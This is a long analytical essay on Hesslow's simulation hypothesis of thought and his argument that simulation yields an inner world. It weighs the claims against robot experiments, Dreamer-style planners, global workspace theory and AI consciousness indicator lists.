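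A computer can apply one set of connection strengths to a thousand rollouts and keep the results apart. Hesslow's hypothesis requires the brain to simulate views in the same visual cortex it uses to see. Ten views simulated there at once would presumably interfere with one another, much as imagined patterns interfere with faint real ones, though the brain might manage a few alternatives by switching rapidly between them. Evidence that people can simulate a large number of visual scenes at the same moment would support a separate simulation system and count against Hesslow.

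### Two ways to implement the hypothesis

Whether any of these systems implements the simulation hypothesis also depends on what "implement" means. One possibility is that a system only needs covert actions that cause predicted perceptions, which in turn cause further covert actions. It would not matter what the system was made of or whether it used the same parts for anything else.

Hesslow can't mean that every system that selects actions and works out their results without carrying them out is thinking. On that reading, a simple chess program with hand-written rules would think, because it selects a move, works out the resulting position, selects a reply, and so on, without touching a piece. So would a brain with a special organ for simulation that had nothing to do with moving or seeing, and Hesslow explicitly rejects theories that propose such an organ.

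On the stricter reading, a system must simulate with the same machinery it uses to act and perceive. *Social Cognition for Human-Robot Symbiosis* distinguishes simulation theory from Grush's emulation theory by the requirement that an imagined action rely on the same neural mechanisms as the real one. Hesslow cites robots as evidence that his mechanism works, so he can hardly require nerve cells, which would exclude every computer. The reasonable requirement is that a system reuse its own parts for acting and perceiving, whatever they are made of.

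By this standard, Dreamer implements most of the hypothesis while it is learning. Its policy selects imagined actions just as it selects real ones, and each imagined action leads to a predicted state that takes the place of a perceived one and prompts the next action. Dreamer doesn't implement the hypothesis at all while it is acting, because it isn't simulating anything then. V-JEPA 2-AC can reasonably be said to plan, but not in Hesslow's way, because it has no ordinary responses that simulated perceptions could prompt. MuZero is closer to Hesslow's account in how it chooses actions, because a learned policy guides its search. However, its imagined states are less like perceptions, since they are trained only to predict rewards, values and the policy.

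Dreamer's success is better evidence for the hypothesis about people than the rod-sensor robot's blind lap, because it shows that a loop of this kind can teach an agent to do something long and complicated, not just to turn four corners. It doesn't confirm Hesslow's claim that learned associations are sufficient, because Dreamer also depends on a critic, a large store of past experience and a training method that may have no equivalent in the brain. It also doesn't explain how people imagine going to Paris as a single step, since Dreamer 3 imagines individual actions, and 16 of them would take it less than a thousandth of the way to a diamond.

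Dreamer would need few new parts to fit the hypothesis better. Before acting, it could run its policy and world model forward from the present situation and hold back the first action until the critic had evaluated the predicted results. If those results were bad, that action would become less likely, and the policy would then produce another. This is what Hesslow thinks the rat does at the junction. Engineers could compare the modified agent with ordinary Dreamer in a maze where the danger had changed since the agents were last trained, because thinking before acting ought to help most there.

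## The inner world argument, premise by premise

Hesslow believes that a creature or machine that simulates will have an inner world as well as being able to think. His articles of 2002 and 2012 give the argument only a few sentences each. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a creature perceives the outer world, certain activity occurs in its sensory areas and prompts certain responses.
2. When the creature simulates, similar activity occurs and prompts similar responses, without any input from outside.
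3. Therefore a creature that simulates will inevitably seem to have an inner world.

In 2002 Hesslow wrote that simulation comes with internally generated input resembling perceptions of the external world, and that "it will inevitably be accompanied by the experience of an inner world". In 2012 he called the appearance of an inner world "an unavoidable consequence of the simulation process". He reasoned that if covert behaviour can generate perception-like activity, a person can do something that resembles acting and perceiving the results without interacting with the outside world.

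The later version is easier to defend because its conclusion is weaker. If a machine's internal activity resembles the activity of perceiving, the machine does something that resembles perceiving. It doesn't follow that the machine experiences anything, and "experience" is the word Hesslow used in 2002.

In his lecture slides, Hesslow asks what function the inner world has, and answers only that it is an inevitable consequence of simulation. Simulation itself is useful, since it keeps the rat out of the dark box. On this view, evolution only had to produce simulation, and the inner world came with it. The argument therefore depends largely on whether simulation does inevitably produce an inner world.

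### Mirrors, televisions and fuel gauges

Hesslow also uses simulation to answer an old puzzle about mental objects. The steps the traveller sees with her eyes closed aren't in the room, and a surgeon wouldn't find them in her skull either. So her mind seems to contain an object with no physical properties.

Hesslow replies that the object doesn't need to exist to be visible. Besides the television, he gives the example of a man shaving at a mirror, who sees a face behind the glass although there is no face there. The mirror sends his eyes the pattern of light that a face in that position would send, and the traveller's brain does something similar at a later stage.

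The man's face and the people on television exist, though not where they appear to be. But a television can also show a cartoon mouse that exists nowhere, and viewers see it just as easily, so seeing doesn't seem to require an object somewhere.

Another comparison in Hesslow's slides is with a short-circuited measuring instrument. If a wiring fault made a car's fuel gauge point to "full" when the tank was empty, nobody would ask what the extra petrol was made of. This has an advantage over the television comparison, which needs a viewer. If the faulty signal also controlled a pump, the pump would respond as if the tank were full, even if no one looked at the gauge.

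The slides apply the same idea to phantom pain. A woman who has lost a foot may still feel pain in it. Hesslow can explain this without supposing that she has an injured foot in her mind, but it would be absurd to tell her that the pain doesn't exist. He has a good answer to the question of what mental objects are made of, which is that there are none, but he has not explained why seeing or hurting feels like anything.

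In *Facing up to the problem of consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) separates these questions. He points out that "consciousness" is an ambiguous word for many different phenomena, some easier to explain than others. The easy problems concern abilities such as telling things apart, focusing attention and reporting one's own mental states. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

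Hesslow quotes Chalmers's question, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" He takes it partly as asking what mechanism produces the inner world, though he recognises that Chalmers seems to mean more than this elsewhere. A person who stares at a ripe tomato and thinks of nothing else has an inner life in Chalmers's sense, because the red looks a certain way to her, but at that moment she has no inner world in Hesslow's sense, because her experience depends directly on the tomato. Hesslow explains how experience can continue when the eyes are closed, but Chalmers's question also covers ordinary perception like hers.

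### From activity to experience

To reach a conclusion about experience, Hesslow also needs the premise that this kind of sensory activity comes with experience when a creature perceives the outer world. He doesn't state this premise in either article, probably because it seems too obvious. Anyone who can see knows that seeing is an experience, but his assumptions about covert action, simulated perception and anticipation don't explain why it is.

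Even with this premise, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two things can be alike and still differ in the respect that matters. A good photocopy of a banknote looks like money but isn't, because a central bank didn't issue it. Simulated seeing would have to share whatever makes real seeing an experience, and nobody knows what that is. If it lies in the higher visual areas, simulation probably includes it, since imagining and seeing overlap there, but if it lies in the early visual areas, simulation may leave it out.

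Most people experience what they imagine, so for them the conclusion is true whether or not the argument is sound. People with aphantasia are a better test of the claim that an inner world "inevitably" arises. Their visual areas become active when they try to imagine something, yet they report seeing nothing. Hesslow can reply that this activity isn't similar enough to the activity during perception, which fits the evidence that the patterns differ. But then an inner world is inevitable only when the two are similar enough, and he doesn't specify how similar they must be.

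Hesslow also doesn't make clear what he means by saying that experience accompanies simulation. If experience is something separate from brain activity, a law of nature would have to guarantee that they occur together, and he doesn't propose one. If experience is the activity, they trivially occur together, just as there is water wherever there is H₂O, but he then needs an argument that they are the same thing.

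Hesslow's best reply is that only the inner world needed explaining. One puzzle is why people experience the world in front of them, and another is how they can experience one that isn't there. If imagining steps is a partial repetition of seeing them, the second puzzle needs no separate solution. Reducing two puzzles to one is respectable progress. Newton likewise explained the orbits of the planets by the same force that makes apples fall, without explaining why masses attract each other. The reply also fits Hesslow's modest claim in 2012 to have answers to a couple of the problems of consciousness. It works well for people, because each of us can supply the missing premise from our own case.

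#### The echo in the brain

At the end of his slides, Hesslow suggests a more ambitious answer. He returns to the person who sees a red ball and prepares several responses, asks when consciousness arose in her, and answers, "It didn't!" Her responses, including the unfinished ones, call up simulated perceptions, which she can report. When someone asks whether she saw the ball, she says yes because of this "echo in the brain".

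This would also explain the experience of the outer world, but it reverses the original argument. Hesslow first explained the experience of imagined things by their similarity to perceived ones. He now seems to explain the consciousness of perceived things by the simulated perceptions that follow, which would make his reasoning circular.

He could avoid the circle by saying that there is nothing more to experience than what a person can report. Chalmers would object that this leaves out what needs explaining. This answer would also make the original argument unnecessary, because a creature might be able to report internal states that were nothing like its perceptions.

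### The claim about the robot

In *The inner world of a simple robot* (2007), Hesslow and Jirenhed applied the argument to the robot that had driven a lap on its own predictions. They argued that there was a prima facie case for attributing an inner world to it, and discussed several objections. They concluded that the robot was extremely simple, but that they could easily improve it "without adding any new principles" until the description became "intuitively reasonable".

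Hesslow and Jirenhed made a bolder claim in *Must Robots be Zombies?* (2007), presented that November at a symposium on AI and consciousness in Arlington, Virginia. They argued that the robot, or an extended version built on the same principles, has an inner world and also subjective experience "in the same sense as humans". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

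In the abstract of the symposium paper, Hesslow and Jirenhed call an inner world a prerequisite for consciousness in a machine. But if it is only a prerequisite, a machine could have an inner world without being conscious. To get from an inner world to subjective experience, they also need the premise that perceiving is already an experience for the robot.

People can supply that premise from their own experience, but we don't know whether the robot experiences anything when its sensor is on. If it feels nothing as it approaches a real rod, it will presumably feel nothing as it approaches a predicted one, however accurate the prediction. It doesn't help to reply that only the inner world needed explaining, because that reply takes experience of the outer world for granted.

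Another oddity is that the robot, its corridors and its "real" sensor readings were all part of a computer program. Hesslow and Jirenhed could say that the same network would work in a physical robot, but they would then have to decide whether the program already had experiences or would acquire them only in a physical robot.

### Causal chains and internal events

In the slides, Hesslow calls the robot K and raises two objections to the idea that it has an inner world.

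One objection is that K contains only a causal chain, in which some numbers produce others until the wheels turn. Hesslow can answer that the same is true of a brain, with nerve signals in place of numbers. Harnad (2003), in *Can a machine be conscious?*, defines a machine as any causal physical system. On this definition people are machines, so some machines can feel. Being a causal chain therefore doesn't rule out an inner world for K, but it doesn't support one either, since a row of falling dominoes is also a causal chain. Harnad asks which kinds of machine can feel, and how.

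The other objection is that if K's predictions make up an inner world, it is hard to see why every internal event doesn't. For example, when a heating system's thermometer fails, the controller might estimate the temperature from the last reading and how long the boiler has been on, then use the estimate to determine whether to switch the boiler off. It generates its own input and responds to it as it would to a real reading. Hesslow says in his slides that animals and robots can have inner worlds "if their 'brains' can generate their own input". Taken literally, this would include the heating system.

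### Describing and drawing the obstacle

Hesslow answers by imagining a more capable K that could respond differently to different inputs and in many ways to the same input, for example by describing an obstacle in words or drawing it. It could also do all this when the obstacle was only simulated.

This does distinguish K from the heating system. The controller can only switch a boiler on or off, so its estimate replaces a real temperature in only one respect. The improved K could avoid the simulated obstacle, describe it and draw it, much as the traveller can describe her imagined steps or decide to take another street. The more kinds of behaviour a simulated obstacle can guide, the more natural it is to say that K has an obstacle in mind.

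Hesslow and Jirenhed are probably right that the improvement needs no new principle. The original K always responds to the same reading with the same wheel speeds. To draw an obstacle on one occasion and describe it on another, it would need to know which someone wanted. If *q* is the request, the equation for its response changes from

r = policy(s)

to

r = policy(s, q)

The request is just another stimulus, so Hesslow could include it in *s*. Learning to draw and describe would take many more associations, but on his account they would be of the same kind.

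The improvement might not prove that K experiences anything. *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* presents thought experiments about "sensory mimics", people who behave as if they had a sense that they lack. One such mimic might be a woman who sees only in black and white and wears an earpiece that names the colour of whatever she looks at. She could describe a sunset's colours correctly without experiencing them. In the same way, K might describe an obstacle without experiencing one.

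Drawing has the same limitation. Dreamer's decoder can turn predicted states into pictures, so in a sense Dreamer can already draw an obstacle that isn't there, but this doesn't settle whether it experiences the obstacle. *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008) describes an earlier case that is closer to K. Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke grouped a simulated Khepera's sensor readings and movements into a small number of recurring situations. A network learned to predict the next situation, and by feeding its predictions back, it could simulate a journey without moving. The researchers, rather than the robot, then converted the simulated sequence into a picture of what the robot had "imagined", and the robot could do nothing with the picture.

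Hesslow could reply that behaviour is also the only evidence we have about other people's experience. Gamez reports a similar argument by Harnad, who thinks we will have to attribute experience to robots once they can reproduce most human behaviour. But Harnad means a robot whose abilities are indistinguishable from a person's. He thinks such a robot could probably feel, though we could never be certain. A robot that can drive round a square and draw a rod is far less capable than that.

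### What K's signals were like

The premise that simulated activity resembles the activity of perception also fails for K. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow had reported in 2005 that none of their prediction modules produced input that looked like real sensor readings. The argument therefore gives us no reason to think that K has an inner world, even if we accept that ordinary sensing is an experience for it.

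They might look for the resemblance in K's hidden units instead, as the 2005 paper suggested, but some similarity there was likely anyway. Alternatively, they could say that the input only has to prompt the right responses. K would then meet the requirement, but it would no longer have an inner world in the same sense as humans. The traveller's imagined steps look like steps to her, whereas K's signals partly kept count of how far it had got through a turn. If K experienced those signals at all, the experience might be more like counting silently than seeing a corridor.

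Choosing a better robot would largely solve this problem, since the predictions of Svensson's e-puck and Hoffmann's robot did resemble their real input. But making a robot's predictions more like its perceptions won't show whether it experiences either.

### How other researchers have treated the claim

There seems to be no published reply devoted to the two papers of 2007, though Murray Shanahan has criticised Hesslow's approach for not explaining the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The closest published assessment of the robot is in the review by Gamez, which appeared online shortly before the first of the two papers. Gamez divides research on machine consciousness into four areas:

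1. machines that behave as conscious beings do;
2. machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, such as imagination or emotion;
3. machines with an architecture that researchers have proposed as a cause or correlate of human consciousness;
4. machines that really have experiences.

Gamez places the blindfolded robot in the second area, as work on imagination, and sees no necessary connection between that area and the fourth. A computer can model fear without being afraid, just as it can model the price of gold without containing gold.

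The comparison with gold isn't entirely fair to Hesslow. A model of the gold price describes something outside the computer, whereas on his account a simulated perception is the perceptual system itself working without its usual input. This is a good answer for people, but the same question still arises about the robot's ordinary sensing, which may be perception in the full sense or only a model of it.

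Other researchers with similar robots were more cautious. Gamez describes a simulated Khepera that Owen Holland and Rod Goodman used to study internal models. The robot built a record of its surroundings, which it could use to guide its movements, fill in missing data and detect anything unusual. Holland thinks that such models play an important part in human consciousness, but he and Goodman didn't claim that their robot was conscious.

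Some researchers also think that a machine needs much more than K had. Igor Aleksander proposed five minimum requirements for consciousness, which Gamez lists as depiction of the world, imagination, attention, planning and emotion. K had at best the first two. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* (Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues at Lund, 2018) describes a memory system intended to account for many aspects of a robot's inner world, including planning, remembering past events and knowing that hidden objects still exist. It has separate networks for identifying things, locating them and holding them in working memory. Attention controls what passes between the outer and inner worlds, and the system also models the parts of the brain that regulate arousal. Hesslow might say that all of this could develop from associations, but Balkenius and colleagues built much of it in.

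K may still have experiences. According to Gamez, Chalmers has suggested that even thermostats may have simple conscious states. If so, K probably has them too, but its ability to simulate would not be the reason, because K would have them even without its prediction module.

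## Whether it is a theory of consciousness

The inner world argument assumes that ordinary perception is an experience, so it can't be a complete theory of consciousness. But people want such a theory to explain several different things. Suppose the traveller is walking to her friend's flat and thinking about the long flight of steps ahead. A theory might explain what her thoughts contain, and why thinking of the steps makes her think of her suitcase. It might also explain why she is aware of the imagined steps but not of the small adjustments her ankles make on the cobbles, or why being aware of anything feels like something to her.

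Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A theory could explain each of her thoughts without identifying which processes in her brain are conscious. It could also identify every conscious process without explaining why any of them comes with experience, the question Chalmers calls the hard problem.

Hesslow writes mostly about the contents of thought. His three assumptions explain why one thought leads to another and why imagined steps resemble real ones. He addresses experience with his inner world argument. He says almost nothing in his articles about what makes a process conscious, though he makes a surprising suggestion about it in his lecture slides.

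### How much Hesslow has claimed

Hesslow asked in the title of his 1994 paper whether neuroscience will explain consciousness. The title of his 2002 article refers to "conscious thought", and that of his 2012 review only to "cognition". But the abstract of the 2002 article already described the hypothesis as a theory of cognitive function, and Hesslow made his boldest claims between that article and the review, so the change in titles is not good evidence of a gradual retreat. The subtitle of the symposium paper about the robot, *Must Machines Be Zombies?* (Hesslow and Jirenhed, 2007), describes internal simulation as a mechanism for machine consciousness.

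In the introduction to the 2012 review, Hesslow promises plausible answers to "some of the classical philosophical problems of consciousness". Just before his concluding remark, he addresses "a couple" of them, namely what mental objects are made of and how the inner world arises. Both problems mainly concern what people seem to see when nothing is there.

In the same passage, Hesslow replies to Chalmers's hard problem that finding the mechanism behind the inner world is also an important problem. It is, but Chalmers would count it among the easy ones. Chalmers thinks that experience needs a new kind of explanation, and proposes basic principles that link it to physical processes. According to one of these, organisational invariance, two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. Hesslow has no such principle, and he regards his hypothesis's lack of extravagant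 assumptions as a strength. He could adopt organisational invariance, but it would not imply that his robot has experiences, because the robot's few units are not organised like a brain.

In 2002 Hesslow touched on the difference between conscious and unconscious processes. He wrote that people can answer a question a few hundred milliseconds before they are conscious of doing so, and that an inner conversation might therefore arise from unconscious components. If so, something must make the conversation conscious when its components are not. The natural answer for Hesslow would be that covert actions, such as preparing a remark, are unconscious, while simulated perceptions, such as silently hearing it, are conscious. He doesn't state this rule, but it is worth testing.

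### Predictions that people don't notice

Some of the best evidence comes from *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (2002), published in the same journal issue as Hesslow's 2002 article. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith asked which parts of movement control a person is aware of. They assume that the brain uses a forward model to predict the result of each motor command.

A person picking up a cup knows that she wants to lift it without spilling, but she doesn't notice the constant changes in her grip. In one experiment, people pointed at a target that sometimes jumped several degrees while their eyes were moving. Their hands went to the new position even though they hadn't noticed the jump. In another, people became aware of a jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hands had begun to correct for it.

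People can also be unaware that a prediction has failed. In a third experiment, participants used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm stroke their right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The stroke tickled more as the delay grew, although no participant noticed a delay. The brain must therefore have predicted when the stroke would come and registered that it was late.

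But the prediction may be conscious. People feel themselves start to move about 80 milliseconds before they do, so they can't be feeling the movement itself. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that people are normally aware only of the predicted consequences of their movements, and notice the actual consequences when they differ greatly from the prediction.

This partly supports the rule. If Blakemore and colleagues are right, even the ordinary feeling of moving is closer to a simulated perception than to feedback from the limb. But the people who were stroked after a delay didn't notice that the touch came later than their brains had predicted, so they can't have been fully aware of the prediction's timing. Something else must therefore determine when a prediction that can become conscious actually does.

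A stronger objection is that simulation may occur without consciousness during some epileptic seizures. Gamez quotes a case described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, in which a man stopped mid-sentence and his face went blank. He picked up a cup of coffee and drank, touched a vase, and walked slowly to the door. He didn't respond to his name until the seizure passed, and then he looked perplexed. Hesslow thinks most actions trigger a simulation of their probable consequences in advance. If so, the man's brain presumably simulated the taste of the coffee or the feel of the cup, though he was apparently not conscious of either. Rats may offer another example, since cells in the hippocampus replay past routes during sleep, but rats can't report what they experience.

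Hesslow could reply that an automatic movement is too simple to require simulation. But he would then have to specify which actions do require it and show that these are the conscious ones.

### Shanahan's criticism

Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, argues in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006) that the simulation hypothesis may account for the content of conscious thought, but not for what distinguishes conscious from unconscious brain activity. He adopts the hypothesis himself and thanks Hesslow for discussion.

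In *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, Shanahan (2010) sets out the hypothesis and the evidence for it, then remarks that little of this obviously concerns consciousness. He asks what, if anything, the hypothesis implies about a person's inner life. He claims only that conscious thought arises from simulated interaction with the environment, not that it is identical to it.

To fill the gap, Shanahan uses global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces, judging distances and choosing words. These processes compete, and sometimes cooperate, to gain access to a global workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to all of them. Information within a specialised process is unconscious until the workspace broadcasts it. Shanahan compares the workspace to a communications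 network, so it need not be in any one place in the brain.

Some of the evidence comes from words shown too briefly for people to report, but which still influence how they respond to later words. Shanahan's book describes an experiment in which Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of surgical patients. When a word stayed visible long enough to report, fast rhythmic activity increased about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared and stayed high for another 200 milliseconds. Words the patients couldn't report produced no such increase. Shanahan considers this kind of evidence sparse and preliminary, but it compares conscious and unconscious perception directly, which none of Hesslow's evidence does.

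### The robot and the three cylinders

Shanahan built a robot controller that combines a simulation chain with a global workspace. The robot was a simulated Khepera that stood among a green, a red and a blue cylinder, and its camera could see only the object directly in front of it.

The controller has two loops. In the outer loop, the camera image goes to three motor areas, each of which can recommend an action. Each recommendation has a salience, which is the weight the controller gives it. The controller selects the action with the highest salience, but a veto blocks it until its salience passes a threshold.

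Meanwhile, the inner loop predicts what the action would lead to:

1. The picture enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to three association areas, one for each motor area.
2. The association areas produce the views that would follow from the recommended actions.
3. The view that belongs to the selected action replaces the picture in the workspace.
4. Some neurons respond to bad views and lower the action's salience, while others respond to good views and raise it.
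5. If another action now has the highest salience, the controller reloads the original picture and simulates that action instead.

In the run Shanahan reports, the robot faced the green cylinder. It had been set up to treat the blue cylinder, on the left, as good and the red cylinder, on the right, as bad. It was about to turn towards the red one. The table gives the time in cycles of about three-quarters of a second.

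| Cycle | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The green cylinder comes into view |
| 4 | The controller selects a right turn, and the veto holds it back |
| 8 | A predicted view of the red cylinder enters the workspace |
| 11 | The "punish" neurons become active, and the right turn loses salience |
| 13 | The controller selects a left turn instead |
| 16 | The workspace broadcasts the green cylinder again |
| 20 | A predicted view of the blue cylinder enters the workspace, and the "reward" neurons become active |
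| 22 | The left turn passes the threshold, and the veto ends |
| 23 | The robot turns left until it sees the blue cylinder |

The episode took about 17 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Without the veto and the inner loop, the robot would have turned right immediately.

Shanahan compares the task to the experiment in which Tolman and Gleitman's rats avoided the dark box. His robot does what Hesslow thinks the rats did. It also fills two gaps in Hesslow's loop, because it can hold back an action and can return to its starting point, using a separate memory that keeps the original picture. But it can't return to the middle of a simulated sequence, and Shanahan calls its backtracking very crude.

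The controller contained almost 40,000 simulated neurons, each a small lookup table. A neuron that had stored an output for the input 1011 could give the same output for 1010, because the two inputs differ in only one place. Networks of these neurons tend to settle into patterns they have stored, so a network given a rough view of a cylinder can produce a complete one.

Before each run, a script set up which action each cylinder should prompt, which view should follow it, and which views were good or bad, so the robot didn't learn these associations from its own experience. The experiment shows that the design works, but not that a robot could acquire those associations by moving about.

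Shanahan also ran the inner loop without camera input, using arbitrary associations between coloured shapes. The activity alternated between stable periods and bursts of change. During the stable periods, the pattern in the workspace closely matched the patterns in one or more of the association areas, which means that the broadcast had succeeded. Then a new pattern replaced it. Other researchers had reported a similar alternation in brain recordings, and Shanahan suggests that conscious processing may happen in separate steps. The similarity is weak evidence for this, since many systems that settle into one state after another would show the same alternation.

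#### Which part explains consciousness?

On Baars's theory, some of the processing in Shanahan's robot counts as conscious because of the workspace, not the inner loop. If we removed the inner loop, the robot could no longer predict the red cylinder, but the workspace would still broadcast the green one, so the robot's processing of it would still count as conscious. If we instead removed the broadcast and sent each predicted view straight to the neurons that evaluate it, the robot would still turn left, but none of its processing would count as conscious.

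Simulation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness on this theory. It supplies contents that don't come from the senses, which is roughly what Hesslow's hypothesis explains best. The robot's behaviour doesn't show that it needs a workspace, since a simpler controller could make the same choice among three cylinders. Shanahan includes one because a brain has an enormous number of specialised processes and needs a way to find the relevant information among them. His robot is too simple to test this, because it has only six association areas and a new picture enters its workspace automatically, without having to compete for a place.

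Shanahan puts words such as "conscious" and "imagines" in quotation marks when he applies them to the robot, because its surroundings and behaviour are so limited. He wonders whether the quotation marks would be harder to justify for a humanoid robot that had 100,000 such areas and operated in a natural environment.

Global workspace theory doesn't explain why broadcast information should feel like anything, even if the contents of the workspace are exactly the contents of experience. Chalmers made this objection to Baars in 1995. In his book, Shanahan rejects the question of why it should feel like anything. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that the question comes from wrongly treating a person's inner life as hidden from everyone else. In his view, the most a theory can do is account for everything people can observe, including what others say and what happens in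 their brains.

His book proposes a way to study thoughts that don't lead to action. Scientists would first identify the patterns of workspace activity that accompany things people can report seeing or doing. They would then ask people to imagine the same things, for example by having a pianist imagine playing a piece she has learned, and look for similar patterns. If they found similar patterns, they could look for them in people whose minds are wandering. But this method can't easily detect unconscious simulation, because the pianist knows she is imagining the piece. A better test of Hesslow's hypothesis would look for simulations that people can't report but that affect their later choices.

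### "It didn't!"

Hesslow's lecture slides suggest a more radical answer, that nothing in the brain ever becomes conscious at a particular moment. The relevant slides come after the thank-you slide, so he may have kept them in reserve, and it would be unfair to treat them as his settled view.

Hesslow asks at what point the person with the red ball became conscious, and answers, "It didn't!" On this account, she says that she saw the ball because of the simulated after-effects of her responses, such as seeing herself kick it, and there was no earlier moment at which the ball entered her consciousness.

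This is a deflationary theory, because it explains consciousness by explaining why people report it, and leaves nothing else to explain. Daniel Dennett had similarly argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that there is no exact moment when something becomes conscious. Hesslow adds a mechanism, in which these reports depend on the simulated effects of a person's own responses.

Some patients with frontal lobe damage behave roughly as the theory predicts. They use whatever objects are in front of them, whether or not it is appropriate. When asked why, they say they thought the examiner wanted them to. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients don't know what they are going to do until they have done it, and wrongly experience the action as intended. Their reports of an intention therefore seem to come from the action, not the other way round. This doesn't show that healthy people's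 reports arise in the same way.

The experiment with the jumping target is harder to reconcile with the theory. People's hands responded to the jump, which according to the theory should have produced simulated after-effects that they could report, but they reported no jump. Blindsight poses a similar problem. People with this condition, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects they say they can't see.

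To deal with these cases, Hesslow would have to explain why people can report some after-effects but not others. This is nearly Shanahan's original question, with "reportable" in place of "conscious". Hesslow could answer that people can report an after-effect only if it reaches many parts of the brain, including those for speech. But that answer requires something very like a global workspace, so the deflationary theory would still need Shanahan's addition.

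The simulation hypothesis also has to explain why people think there is more to consciousness than what they can report. The after-effects might explain why a woman says she saw a red ball, but not why she might add that red has a special quality that no description of her brain could capture. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano tries to explain such claims with his attention schema theory. In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) argues that the brain controls its attention using a simplified internal model of attention. This model leaves out how attention works, so people who rely on it describe their awareness as mysterious. Hesslow could adopt this explanation, but he would have to accept the kind of internal model he prefers to do without.

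### Cotterill, and Holland and Goodman

The physicist Rodney Cotterill also described thought as internally simulated interaction with the environment, at about the same time as Hesslow, but he was more specific about what makes a brain conscious. Gamez reports that Cotterill considered copies of motor commands, sent from premotor to sensory areas, vital to the brain processes underlying consciousness. Cotterill's paper *On the mechanism of consciousness* predicts that Broca's area might not serve only speech, a prediction its abstract calls surprising.

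To test his theory, Cotterill built CyberChild, a computer simulation of an infant with a stomach, a bladder and a simplified brain. Its blood sugar falls as it uses energy, and it dies if the level reaches zero. It can lift a bottle to its mouth, but to survive, it must ultimately make its needs known to a human operator. Cotterill planned to look for signs of consciousness, such as changes in how it communicated, and to find out which activity in the simulated brain went with them. He was still working on it at the end of 2006.

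The unnoticed adjustments people make to their movements are a problem for Cotterill too. Blakemore and colleagues assume that the brain uses copies of motor commands whenever a person moves. If so, the copies also accompany movements people aren't conscious of, so they can't be enough to make a process conscious. They might still be necessary, but CyberChild could not have established that on its own.

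*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) uses the same signal to explain feeling, which Hesslow's assumptions leave open. An animal needs to distinguish stimulation caused by its own movements from other stimulation, and a copy of the motor command allows it to do so. Vallortigara connects this with the philosopher Thomas Reid's idea that the senses make us both feel and perceive. But a robot could use a copy of its motor commands to make the same distinction, and we would still have to ask whether it felt anything.

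Owen Holland and Rod Goodman's 2003 proposal starts from internal models. Their simulated Khepera robot stored a long journey as a list of recurring situations, such as following a wall, with the number of times each was repeated.

Holland is especially interested in models that include the agent's own body and its relation to its surroundings. This suggests that a process is conscious when it belongs to such a model. But the brain also needs a model of the body to correct the hand's movement during a reach, and people are often unaware of those corrections. So Holland would have to explain what distinguishes a conscious model from an unconscious one. Hesslow allows that learned associations could be called a model, so the two proposals largely agree about the contents of thought.

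| Proposal | What do thoughts contain? | What makes a process conscious? | Why does it feel like anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesslow, articles | Simulated actions and perceptions | No clear answer | Simulation resembles perception, which he assumes is an experience |
| Hesslow, slides | The same | The person can report its after-effects | There is nothing further to explain |
| Shanahan | The same | The workspace broadcasts it | He rejects the question |
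| Cotterill | Simulated interaction with the environment | Perhaps copies of motor commands in sensory areas | No explanation |
| Holland and Goodman | Whatever the internal model describes | Perhaps its place in a model of the agent | No explanation |

### Surveys and checklists

Current surveys do not treat the simulation hypothesis as a leading theory of consciousness. Seth and Bayne's *Theories of consciousness* concentrates on higher-order theories, global workspace theories, integrated information theory, and theories based on feedback and prediction in the brain. Hesslow's hypothesis has something in common with the last of these, but it is about what happens when the brain's input is missing, not mainly about how the brain interprets that input.

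Some recent theories do start from movement, as his does. *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness* (Graziano and Morsella, 2020) compares attention schema theory with passive frame theory, in which consciousness is a field of information that helps a person choose actions suited to the situation. Both theories emphasise actions that a person has not yet performed. But they explain what consciousness does for such actions, and neither includes the claim that simulating an action is enough to produce consciousness.

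*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 indicators for assessing whether an AI system could be conscious. Four come from global workspace theory, and others from attention schema theory, predictive processing, and ideas about agency and embodiment. None requires a system to simulate an action and its result without carrying the action out.

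Several indicators overlap with parts of Hesslow's hypothesis. The embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, and to use that model in perception or control. This is very close to anticipation, but a robot could satisfy it by using predictions to steer while it moves, without ever simulating anything offline. Another indicator is perception that a system partly generates itself, which resembles simulated perception. A third requires the system to distinguish reliable perceptions from noise. Hesslow's hypothesis includes no such mechanism, although the traveller needs one to tell imagined steps from real ones.

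In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues again derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They assume for the sake of argument that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, and use the indicators to adjust their estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. Satisfying one indicator does not by itself prove that a system is conscious. A planner that fitted the simulation hypothesis would probably satisfy the embodiment indicator, and perhaps the one for agency, but it could lack a global workspace and any means of monitoring its own perceptions.

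### What a planner would show

Suppose engineers changed Dreamer to simulate before every move, so that it fitted the simulation hypothesis closely even while acting. What we could conclude about consciousness from this would depend on how we interpret the hypothesis.

If the simulation hypothesis is a theory of the contents of thought, the modified Dreamer would show that a machine can produce a train of thought in much the way Hesslow thinks people do. Its predicted states would be about trees and diamonds, just as the traveller's thoughts are about steps and suitcases. This would be an important result about thinking, but it would leave open whether any of the machine's thoughts were conscious.

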